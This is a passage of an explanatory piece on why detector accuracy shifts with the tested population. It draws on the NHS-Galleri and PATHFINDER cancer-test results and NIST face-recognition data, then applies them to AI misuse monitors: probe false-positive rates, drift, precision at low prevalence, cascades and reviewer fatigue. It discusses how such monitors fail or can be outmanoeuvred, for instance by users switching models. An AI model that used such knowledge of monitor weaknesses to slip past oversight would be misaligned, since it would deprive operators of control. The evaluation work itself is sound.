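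The first study, the Circulating Cell-free Genome Atlas (CCGA), included about 15,000 people with and without cancer at 142 sites in the US and Canada (*Transforming cancer screening*). GRAIL developed the test on the first two parts of the study and validated it on the third, which Klein, Richards and colleagues published in 2021. The next study, PATHFINDER, enrolled 6,662 symptom-free adults aged 50 or older in seven US health networks (*Current Challenges of Methylation-Based Liquid Biopsies in Cancer Diagnostics*). Schrag, Beer and colleagues published its results in 2023. *Galleri Blood Test Confirms Cancer in 62% of Positive Screens* (Particle.news) gives early results for 23,161 participants in the larger PATHFINDER 2. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's accuracy in NHS-Galleri, a randomized trial in England with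 three annual rounds of testing.

| Study | People tested | Specificity (95% interval) | Sensitivity, all cancers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCGA, third part | 2,823 patients and 1,254 people without cancer | 99.5% (99.0% to 99.8%) | 51.5% (49.6% to 53.3%) |
| PATHFINDER | 6,662 adults without symptoms | 99.1% (98.9% to 99.3%) | 29% (22% to 38%) |
| PATHFINDER 2, early results | 23,161 adults without symptoms | 99.6% (about 99.5% to 99.7%) | 40.4% (about 35% to 46%) |
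| NHS-Galleri, round 1 | 70,325 adults aged 50 to 78 | 99.56% (99.51% to 99.61%) | 37.2% (34.4% to 40.0%) |
| NHS-Galleri, round 2 | 64,498 of them | 99.60% (99.54% to 99.64%) | 27.1% (24.4% to 30.0%) |
| NHS-Galleri, round 3 | 62,323 of them | 99.50% (99.45% to 99.56%) | 26.7% (24.0% to 29.6%) |
| NHS-Galleri, all rounds | 197,146 tests | 99.55% (99.52% to 99.58%) | 30.7% (29.1% to 32.4%) |

The intervals for PATHFINDER 2 are estimates from its published percentages. Its final specificity (99.64%) and sensitivity (39.3%) are close to the early figures.

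#### Why specificity held

Specificity was 99.5% in the case-control study, the third part of CCGA, and 99.55% in the trial. These figures are less comparable than they look, because the CCGA estimate rests on only about six false positives and its interval for the FPR runs from 0.2% to 1.0%. PATHFINDER, the first prospective study, had an FPR of 0.9%, which is nearly twice CCGA's estimate but still within that interval. GRAIL then refined the test to pick up fewer blood disorders that can precede cancer, and the refined version had a specificity of 99.5% on the PATHFINDER samples. The similar specificity in the case-control study and the trial is therefore partly due to this refinement.

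The trial's estimate is far more precise, with 864 false positives in 194,095 tests of people without cancer. Its interval is calculated as if each person's annual tests were independent. Since nobody had more than three tests, allowing for dependence could widen the interval by a factor of at most 1.7.

Specificity also held because, as Neal and colleagues explain, it depends only on people without cancer, but it still varies with who those people are. The FPR was 0.18% for participants in their fifties and 0.76% for those in their seventies, and 0.55% for men and 0.35% for women. The cause of the age difference is uncertain. A health service that tested only people in their seventies would have about four times as many false positives per thousand tests as one that tested only people in their fifties.

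Some of these false positives were probably mislabeled. The cancer registry records only new cancers, so 36 people whose old cancer had returned counted as false positives. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds, 44 of them in a part of the body the test had indicated.

#### Why sensitivity fell

Sensitivity fell from 51.5% in CCGA to 37.2% in the trial's first round, then to about 27%. One reason is that the test detects early-stage cancers less often. In CCGA, it detected 17% of stage I cancers, which are small and local, but 90% of stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs. Two thirds of the cancers it missed in the trial were at stage I or II when doctors found them.

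Sensitivity also depends on the mix of cancer types in the population. Over the whole trial, the test detected 32 of 36 liver and bile duct cancers but only 4 of 157 melanomas. Prostate cancer had the largest effect on the overall figure, with 103 cases detected and 713 missed. Without it, sensitivity would have been about 37% instead of 30.7%. For 12 types that cause most cancer deaths, LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 54.7%.

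Some of the fall in sensitivity also comes from a change in what counted as a missed cancer. CCGA's patients already had cancer when they gave blood. The trial counted every cancer diagnosed within 12 months of a negative result as missed, even if the tumour was tiny or absent on the day of the test.

The further fall after the first round has another cause. The first round could detect cancers that had built up in the population over several years. Later rounds could detect only new cancers and those that the test or the doctors had missed before, which were harder to detect. For the 12 deadliest types, sensitivity fell from 63.4% in the first round to 47.6% in the second and was 50.7% in the third, although the test hadn't become worse.

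### An accurate test that missed its main goal

*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome of NHS-Galleri, whose main purpose was to find out whether the test helps people. The trial team invited about 1.5 million people and enrolled 142,250. They tested the blood of a random half and stored the blood of the other half, who served as the control group. The primary endpoint was a reduction in stage III and IV cancers of the 12 deadly types, which the designers had projected at about 20%.

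| Cancers of the 12 types | Tested group | Control group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III or IV (primary endpoint) | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) |
| Stage IV | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.30) |

The trial missed its primary endpoint, and the interval excludes the projected 20% reduction over this period. The tested group had 360 stage III cancers and the control group had 287, a difference that outweighed the fall in stage IV cancers. Across all cancer types, emergency diagnoses fell from 286 to 225.

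The NHS-Galleri announcement opens with the fall in stage IV cancers and quotes a chief investigator on a reduction of more than 20%. That figure fits the second and third rounds, in which stage IV cancers of the 12 types fell by 22% and 26%. Over the whole trial they fell by 14%, with a confidence interval that reaches zero. The trial's statistical plan ended formal testing once the primary endpoint failed, so the secondary results can suggest an effect but not confirm it.

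Sasieni and colleagues suggest that the test led doctors to diagnose some cancers earlier. Some cancers found at stage III in the tested group might otherwise have been found at stage IV, and comparable cancers in the control group may not have caused symptoms yet. If so, the excess of stage III cancers should shrink with longer follow-up. Another possibility is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group, and the data can't yet distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis.

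High accuracy couldn't show that the test helped patients. The test also has to find a cancer sooner than doctors otherwise would have, the earlier diagnosis has to change the treatment, and the new treatment has to work better. Even a fall in late-stage cancers might not save lives. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* quotes a researcher who had compared late-stage diagnoses with deaths in screening for five cancer types. The researcher said the relationship is unknown for many of the other types these tests detect. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* had raised doubts about the trial's endpoint and three-year follow-up while the trial was still running.

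*Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes the accompanying journal editorial, which gave "an unambiguous 'no'" when considering whether Grail's test is ready for population-wide screening. The director of the US National Cancer Institute also said that the data don't support widespread use (*Letai*, The Cancer Letter, 2026). An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration was divided, and one member changed his vote twice (*This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*, McGill University).

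A misuse detector could likewise have high recall and a very low FPR and still prevent little harm. It might flag misuse only after the model has given the dangerous answer, or the people it blocks might switch to another model.

### Strangers who look alike

In face recognition, the false match rate depends on which strangers the tester compares. Random pairs mostly differ in sex, age or origin, which makes them easy to tell apart. Suppose a database has equal numbers of men and women, five equal age groups and four equal regions of origin, each independent of the others. Only one random pair in 40 is alike in all three respects. In the extreme case where only these pairs produce false matches, an overall rate of 1 in 100,000 means a rate of 1 in 2,500 among them. Someone who borrows a passport will look for an owner who resembles them, so a border agency needs to know the rate for similar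 pairs.

For NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3: Demographic Effects* (December 2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. At a fixed threshold, false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. Rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for middle-aged adults. Developers have improved their algorithms since 2019, so these figures may not describe current products.

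A threshold that meets a strict target in one group can miss it in another. If a vendor sets the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 in the group with the lowest rate, a group with a rate 100 times higher will have a false match in 1 of every 100 comparisons. A laboratory that recruits all its volunteers in one country may never see this difference.

The NIST study also found that miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, which was much less than the variation in false-positive rates. With Galleri, the false-positive rate was more stable and the detection rate fell. A developer therefore can't assume that either rate will hold in a new population.

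### One threshold on coding sessions and security questions

Alfano and colleagues measured how population affects an AI monitor in their November 2026 study of cyber misuse. They trained their probe on 52,387 conversations from deployed systems, two data vendors (Gray Swan and Handshake), and an automated campaign in which one language model tried to get harmful help from another. A language model labelled each passage by working through a fixed series of policy questions.

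Alfano and colleagues describe the benign validation sessions, on which they set the 1% and 5% thresholds, as challenging. They then ran the probe at those thresholds on three further sets of benign cases:

| Benign cases | Number | Flagged at the 1% setting (95% interval) | Flagged at the 5% setting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions from the same sources | 3,454 | 0.98% (0.6% to 1.3%) | 5.44% (4.4% to 6.5%) |
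| Ordinary coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 3,217 | 0.09% (0.03% to 0.27%) | 0.56% (0.35% to 0.88%) |
| Security questions (CyberSecEval) | 750 | 2.00% (1.2% to 3.3%) | 5.73% (4.3% to 7.6%) |

The security questions come from a test of false refusals, so they are harmless requests on subjects a cautious model might refuse to discuss. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged them 21 times as often as coding sessions, but it flagged only three coding sessions, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 74. At the 5% setting, the ratio was 10. The gap per exchange must be even larger, because a security question is a single request and a coding session can reach a million tokens. The intervals for the coding sessions are too narrow if many sessions come from the same repositories.

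The change of population affected other detectors differently. At the 5% setting, the three language-model monitors flagged at most 0.09% of coding sessions and between 2.3% and 3.3% of security questions, both well below target. The comparison with the probes is inexact for coding sessions, because the language models judged each session as a whole while the probes scored every token. A simpler probe, which scores each token without memory of earlier ones, flagged about as many coding sessions as the main probe (0.65%) but fewer security questions (3.73%), so a test on coding sessions alone would not have shown the difference between the two probes.

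#### Differences within the test set

The 0.98% on new sessions from the same sources is itself an average over very different rates. The number of benign sessions from each source follows from the published percentages and totals:

| Source | Benign sessions | Flagged, 1% setting | Flagged, 5% setting | Harmful sessions detected, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated campaign | 1,413 | 0.21% | 2.48% | 92.1% |
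| Deployment data | 1,818 | 1.32% | 6.93% | 72.7% |
| Gray Swan | 57 | 1.75% | 19.30% | 77.0% |
| Handshake | 166 | 3.61% | 9.64% | 93.2% |

A developer who tested only on the automated campaign would have reported an FPR of 0.21% and a recall of 92%. On the deployment data, the FPR was six times as high and recall was 19 percentage points lower. The Gray Swan figures are based on one and eleven flagged sessions, so they show little except that the rate at the 5% setting is probably high.

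Even the deployment data can't be a random sample of ordinary use, because 1,459 of the 3,277 sessions contained harm. The SWE-chat sessions also come from real users, and the probe flagged them about a fourteenth as often. A developer who reports a rate "on real traffic" should say which users and tasks the traffic came from and how it was selected.

The source of the training data mattered too. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe only on the automated campaign and another on a mixture of all sources, with about 320,000 labelled passages each. They scored both by the standardized partial area up to an FPR of 10%:

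| Training data | Score on new campaign sessions | Score on deployment and vendor sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| All sources | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Changes within the campaign had much smaller effects. The researchers trained on simulated tools and tested on real ones, trained on direct requests and tested on adversarial ones, and changed which model produced the conversations. In five of the six comparisons, the score changed by at most 0.012, and in the sixth it fell by 0.029. A developer can vary a synthetic data generator in many ways and still miss much of what real users do.

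The FPR for passages also depends heavily on the sessions they come from. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.80% of the passages in wholly benign sessions but 21.0% of the benign passages in harmful sessions. The published average of 10.83% therefore implies that about half of all benign passages, and about 96% of the flagged ones, came from harmful sessions. The researchers read some of those flagged passages, and many appeared to be harmful but mislabeled as benign, so the true rate in harmful sessions is probably below 21%.

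The relevant rate depends on what the operator does after a flag. If the operator ends the session, later flags in a harmful session make no difference, so the rate for wholly benign sessions is the one that matters. If the operator blocks only the harmful part and lets the user continue, false flags in the rest of the session matter too.

### Easy and hard negatives

The coding sessions are mostly easy negatives, benign cases that look nothing like misuse, while the security questions are hard negatives, benign cases that resemble it. Developers should report the FPR on both. The rate on ordinary traffic largely determines how many false flags an operator will have to handle, and the rate on hard negatives determines how often the detector flags people whose legitimate work looks suspicious.

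Suppose a security analyst asks 50 benign questions, each with a 2% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the analyst has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. A programmer with a 0.09% chance of a false flag per coding session would need about 1,100 sessions to reach the same risk.

A threshold based only on hard negatives can be stricter than the operator needs. An operator willing to flag up to 1% of ordinary coding sessions could use the probe's 5% setting, which flagged 0.56% of them. That would raise the share of harmful sessions detected in the main test set from 80% to 94%, but it would nearly triple the false flags on security questions.

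To estimate the FPR on a particular service, the operator weights each group's rate by its share of benign traffic:

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. With the probe's two rates, and each security question counted as a session of its own, the results are:

| Security questions as a share of benign traffic | FPR at the 1% setting | FPR at the 5% setting |
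|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.61% |
| 5% | 0.19% | 0.82% |
| 20% | 0.47% | 1.59% |

Estimating the weights takes fairly little work, since reviewers or a language model only have to sort a random sample of traffic by topic. If 5% of 2,000 sampled sessions are about security, the margin of error is about one percentage point. It is harder to make sure the groups cover all the traffic. A novelist's questions about a fictional hacker belong to neither group in this example, so there is no measured rate for them to use in the formula.

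The operator also has to decide how many test cases to take from each group. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise when the number from group i is proportional to

wᵢ × √(FPRᵢ × (1 − FPRᵢ)).

If security questions are 5% of traffic, they should be about 20% of the test cases, given the probe's rates at the 1% setting. Hard negatives should therefore be sampled at about four times their share of traffic, but most of the test set should still be ordinary sessions. To measure the false-positive rate on security questions to within about 30%, the operator needs about 1,500 of them by the rule of 30, whatever their share of traffic.

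### Drift after the test

Even a test set that matches today's traffic becomes outdated, partly because what users ask about changes. According to Alfano and colleagues, language models uncovered critical vulnerabilities in widely used software in October 2026, and cyberattacks increased during what became known as "Black October". Defenders presumably had more questions about security too. If such questions rose from 5% to 20% of an operator's benign traffic, the FPR at the 1% setting in the example above would rise from 0.19% to 0.47%, with no change to the detector or the threshold.

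The content within a topic can also change. For example, news from the Middle East led Anthropic's nuclear classifier to flag conversations about current events. A short test period may miss such changes. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues published for Anthropic's newest system covers only December 2025, when students and office workers may have used the system differently because of the holidays.

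A probe also depends on the activations of one particular model. If the developer updates that model, the probe's inputs change even if users ask the same questions. A language-model monitor that reads only the text doesn't depend on activations, but the updated model may write different answers, which would change the monitor's inputs too.

The detector itself can also change the population, as screening did in NHS-Galleri. If an operator bans the users whose misuse the detector catches, more and more of the remaining misuse will be cases it misses. Recall will then fall even if the detector works as well as before on any given case.

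A change in the false-positive rate is easy to overlook when a study reports specificity instead. Between the second and third rounds of NHS-Galleri, the false-positive rate rose by more than a fifth, from 0.40% to 0.50%, while specificity fell only from 99.60% to 99.50%. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large between two given rounds about 2% of the time. The participants were a year older in the third round, which could explain part of the rise.

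An operator can watch for drift by counting flags. A detector with an FPR of 0.05% produces about 500 false flags in a million benign exchanges, and if the flags are independent, the count will usually fall between about 455 and 545. On a service with a million exchanges a week, a 20% rise would therefore stand out within a week. Flags that cluster by user make the count more variable, so the operator should derive the normal range from past weeks. A rise could come from more misuse or more false positives, so reviewers still have to label a random sample of the flags.

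Running the detector on a fixed set of benign conversations after every update helps locate the cause. If the rate on that set changes, the update changed the detector's behaviour. If it stays the same while the rate on live traffic rises, the traffic has changed. The operator should also count flags separately by topic, because a large change in a small group can have little effect on the total. If chemistry questions make up 0.1% of traffic and their FPR doubles from 2% to 4%, the overall FPR rises by only 0.002 percentage points.

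## What a flag is worth when misuse is rare

The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on how common misuse is as well as on the detector. Suppose an operator handles 10 million conversations, and 100 of them (1 in 100,000) contain misuse. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100. With a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 benign conversations. Only 90 of the 5,090 flags are correct, a PPV of 1.8%, so reviewers read about 57 flags for each case of misuse they find.

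Dividing these counts by the number of conversations gives the general formula, in which π is the prevalence of misuse:

PPV = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

The same relation is simpler in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × recall / FPR.

The last factor, recall / FPR, is the likelihood ratio of a flag, here 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and so rise only to about 1 to 56. The following table gives the PPV at a recall of 90%:

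| Share of misuse in traffic | FPR 1% | FPR 0.05% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 15% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8% |

For half the flags in the example to be correct, the detector could make only 90 false flags, an FPR of about 1 in 110,000. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes about 330,000 independent benign conversations without a false flag. By the rule of 30, measuring it takes about 3.3 million independent benign conversations. Improving recall helps much less than lowering the FPR. Perfect recall would raise the PPV only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 3.5%.

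### How many positive Galleri tests were right

The English trial of the Galleri blood test shows what a PPV looks like when researchers follow up everyone. Swanton, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *NHS-Galleri*, give these totals for the three annual rounds:

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 937 | 864 | 1,801 |
| Negative result | 2,114 | 193,231 | 195,345 |

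The PPV was 52.0% (95% interval 49.7% to 54.3%). NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* explains to the public that of 200 people tested, two get a positive result, and one of those two has cancer. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 69, while a flag from the invented misuse detector multiplies the odds of misuse by 1,800. The PPV is still much higher for the cancer test because doctors diagnosed cancer after 1.5% of the tests, making it about 1,500 times as common as misuse in the example.

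In the first round alone, the PPV was 58.0% (54.4% to 61.6%). It fell later partly because earlier screening had already found some of the cancers. The first round, which GRAIL (2026) calls the "prevalent" round, could detect cancers that had gone undetected in earlier years, and participants diagnosed with cancer did not have to return for further tests. Cancer should therefore have been less prevalent in the later rounds, which lowers the PPV.

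The published percentages and counts make it possible to check how much this mattered:

| | First round | Second and third rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 70,325 | 126,821 |
| Positive results | about 721 | about 1,080 |
| Positive results followed by a cancer diagnosis | about 418 | about 519 |
| PPV | 58.0% | 48.1% |
| Tests followed by a cancer diagnosis | 1.60% | 1.52% |
| Sensitivity | 37.2% | 26.9% |
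| FPR | 0.44% | 0.45% |

Prevalence fell by about a twentieth, while sensitivity fell by more than a quarter. On a log-odds scale, lower sensitivity accounts for about four fifths of the drop in positive predictive value (PPV). Ageing may have hidden part of the fall in prevalence, because participants were a year older in each round. About a tenth of them had dropped out by the second year, and those who stayed may have had a different risk of cancer from those who left.

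If a misuse detector leads to bans, its PPV could fall in the same way, even with a constant FPR.

*Safety and Performance Results from Pathfinder 2* (Giridhar, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports 287 positive results among 32,007 people in North America. Of those who tested positive, 173 had cancer, a PPV of 60.3% (54.5% to 65.8%). PATHFINDER 2 tested each person once, so its PPV should be compared with that of the English trial's first round. The two intervals overlap widely.

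The two studies also counted returning cancers differently. PATHFINDER 2 included 22 recurrences among its 173 true positives, whereas the English trial counted 36 people with recurrences as false positives. Under the English rule, the PPV in PATHFINDER 2 would be 151 out of 287, or 52.6%. Under the PATHFINDER 2 rule, the English trial's overall PPV would rise from 52.0% to 54.0%. GRAIL's *NHS-Galleri Trial FAQs* tells patients that around 62% of people with a positive result will have cancer, a figure from another study. For someone who takes the test every year, the 48% from the later English rounds is probably a better guide.

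### The base-rate argument and the replies to it

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before those working on AI monitoring did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector with perfect recall would raise two true alarms and one false alarm a day, for a PPV of 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the PPV would be 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, even a detector with perfect recall would raise 100 false alarms a day, and its PPV would be about 2%.

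Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit what intrusion detection systems can do. He argued that one should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions, not the number of harmless events. He also doubted that people would keep responding to alarms that were wrong half the time. No one had tested this for intrusion detection, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting such a device. In the studies he reviewed, the detectors that looked for unusual behaviour all had FPRs at least ten times too high, while the best of the others came close to what he required.

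The calculation assumes that a single alarm on a single event has to be convincing by itself. The main replies drop that assumption.

In a cascade, a second detector examines only what the first one flags. Suppose that, of the 5,090 flagged conversations, the second detector keeps 90% of the misuse and 2% of the benign ones. That leaves 81 true flags and 100 false ones, so the PPV rises from 1.8% to 45% while recall falls from 90% to 81%. The second detector can be slow and expensive to run because it reads only one conversation in 2,000. Its false-positive rate is also far easier to measure, since about 1,500 benign flags from the first detector are enough.

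The second check can also be a quick look by a person. If reading a flagged conversation takes five minutes, 5,090 flags take 424 hours. If reviewers first spend half a minute on a summary of each conversation, and can dismiss 90% of the benign ones without dismissing any misuse, the summaries take 42 hours and the remaining 590 conversations take 49. This reduces the total time by more than three quarters.

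Another option is to pool the evidence about each user. Suppose ten of 100,000 users are misusers who each make ten harmful requests, and everyone else has 100 benign conversations a month. If false flags are independent, about 4,900 benign users get at least one flag, but only about two get three or more. Nearly all the misusers get at least three. Acting on three flags instead of one raises the PPV for users from 0.2% to about 83%.

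This result depends heavily on false flags being independent of one another. Suppose instead that 1% of users are people such as toxicologists, and that the detector flags 5% of their conversations, as in an earlier example. About 880 of these 1,000 users then collect three or more flags, and the PPV is about 1%. Pooling adds up a detector's systematic mistakes along with the evidence of misuse, so the operator has to know how false flags are distributed across users. Pooling also misses people who make a single harmful request or split their requests among several accounts.

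A person or a language model can sometimes avoid this by reading the flagged conversations together instead of counting them. Anthropic's second system did this when it identified the conversations flagged by the company's nuclear classifier as being about the news. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring the signals, which makes the system useless.

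### Restating a benchmark's precision

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic, so they report higher precision than a detector would have in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

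They then tested their own detectors. One had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 76% at the 44% attack rate of the benchmark they used. Changing the proportion of benign sessions that resemble attacks also moved the precision at a 2% attack rate between 3.9% and 11.7%.

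A reader can restate a published precision without access to the data. If t is the share of misuse in the benchmark and π the share in the traffic of interest,

new odds = benchmark odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [t / (1 − t)],

where the odds are precision / (1 − precision). *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives an equivalent formula for counts of true and false positives. The F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), can then be recalculated from the new precision, since recall does not depend on prevalence.

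The restated scores can put detectors in a different order. Detectors C and D in the following table are invented:

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.1% |
| Precision, half the cases misuse | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| F1, half the cases misuse | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Precision, 1 case in 10,000 misuse | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| F1, 1 case in 10,000 misuse | 0.02 | 0.10 |

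On the balanced benchmark, the detectors have nearly the same precision, but C has a clearly higher F1. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, D is ahead on both measures. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that the area under the precision-recall curve can also rank two detectors differently at different prevalences. They warn that a researcher could choose the prevalence at which a favoured method wins, and recommend plotting the score over a range of prevalences.

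Ranking detectors by precision at fixed thresholds is simpler, because the order depends only on each detector's ratio of recall to FPR, not on prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026), which benchmarks tools that check citations for invented references, found essentially the same ranking at every prevalence from 1% to 5%. With 2% of references invented, about 16% of the best independent tool's flags were correct. The most aggressive tools caught at least 87% of the invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags were correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that had 9.4 times its FPR. At a prevalence of 1%, the single detector's precision was 57% and the ensemble's was 13%, which reversed the practical conclusion from the benchmark.

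Brabec and colleagues advise against building a test set with a realistic share of misuse, which some developers try as a solution to this problem. If misuse makes up 1 case in 10,000, a set with 100,000 benign examples would contain only ten misuse cases. A detector that caught nine of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 60% to 98%. It is better to use every available misuse and benign case, measure recall and FPR separately, and then calculate precision.

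### How uncertain the PPV is

Errors in recall, FPR and prevalence carry over into the calculated PPV. Brabec and colleagues prove that if recall and FPR are each known to within 30% of their values, the resulting range for the PPV is at most 30 percentage points wide at any given prevalence. The range can be that wide when the PPV is near 50%, but it is much narrower when the PPV is close to 0 or 100%.

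Prevalence is usually the larger problem, because an operator may not know it to within a factor of ten. Suppose a test produced 30 false flags in 60,000 benign conversations. The FPR is 0.05%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.034% to 0.071%. At a recall of 90%, the PPV is then:

| Share of misuse in traffic | FPR 0.034% | FPR 0.05% | FPR 0.071% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 15% | 11% |
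| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The PPV changes by a factor of about two across each row and about 80 down each column. An operator who wants a single interval can draw thousands of random values for recall, FPR and prevalence from distributions that describe what is known about each, calculate the PPV for each draw and take the middle 95% of the results. The distributions for recall and FPR come from the test counts, but the one for prevalence is largely a guess. Giving each prevalence its own row shows how much the PPV depends on that guess.

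An operator who knows the flag rate, recall and FPR can calculate the prevalence, π, from the flag-rate formula given earlier. This works when misuse is much more common than false flags. When the FPR exceeds the prevalence, nearly all the flags are false, and a small error in the FPR affects the flag count more than the misuse does. In 10 million conversations, the interval above corresponds to between about 3,400 and 7,100 false flags, so a total of 5,090 flags is compatible with no misuse and with about 1,900 cases of it.

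To tell 90 true flags from none, the operator would have to know the FPR to within less than 2% of its value. Measuring it that precisely would require a test on about 24 million benign conversations, which would produce about 12,000 false flags. Even then, the number of false flags in the live traffic would vary by about 70 by chance.

An operator can estimate the PPV by labelling a random sample of flags, without knowing the prevalence or the FPR. If reviewers find 9 cases of misuse in 500 flags, the estimated PPV is 1.8%, with a Wilson interval from about 0.9% to 3.4%. Estimating the total amount of misuse still requires the recall on live traffic.

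### Reviewers who seldom see a real case

Labels and final decisions often come from people, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

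Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the same effect on specialists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Including these, about 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where the rate was 50%.

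| | Clinic, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The difference in wrong reports could be due to chance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient's care depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory.

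In earlier laboratory work with radiologists, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which seemed to conflict with this result. But that area does not depend on where a reader sets the threshold for reporting a case, and when Gur's team reanalysed the data, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people required an average of 1.8 standard deviations more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change measurably.

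The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than large ones, and usable data were available for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Most of the experiments used prevalences between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%.

Feedback after every decision made the shift larger, probably because it kept reminding people how rare the targets were. Without feedback, some experiments found no shift, and others found the opposite, with people who sorted items into categories beginning to put more of the doubtful items in the rare category. Misuse reviewers could therefore become too strict and dismiss real misuse, which would make the measured PPV too low, or start to see misuse in borderline conversations, which would make it too high.

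These experiments used images, so the size of the effect for people who read conversations is unknown. If the effect were as large as it was for the radiologists, the case for cascades would be stronger. Reviewers who missed 30% of the misuse among the 5,090 original flags would find 63 of the 90 cases. The second detector would discard nine of the 90 cases, but nearly half of the remaining flags would be true. Reviewers who then missed only 12% of the misuse would find 71 of the remaining 81 cases, eight more than without the second detector.

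Other remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that mixing known cancers into the images was no better than having two people read each image. Evans and colleagues still suggest inserting known cases routinely to audit readers, and an operator could slip known misuse into the review queue to measure how much its reviewers miss.

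### Setting the threshold by cost

A PPV of 1.8% would be disastrous if every flag led to a police report, but it might be perfectly acceptable if a flag only sent the question to a more cautious model. The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let L be the loss that the operator prevents by acting on a case of misuse, and C the cost of acting on a benign conversation. If a conversation has probability p of being misuse, acting on it is worthwhile when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × C, which means when

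p > C / (C + L).

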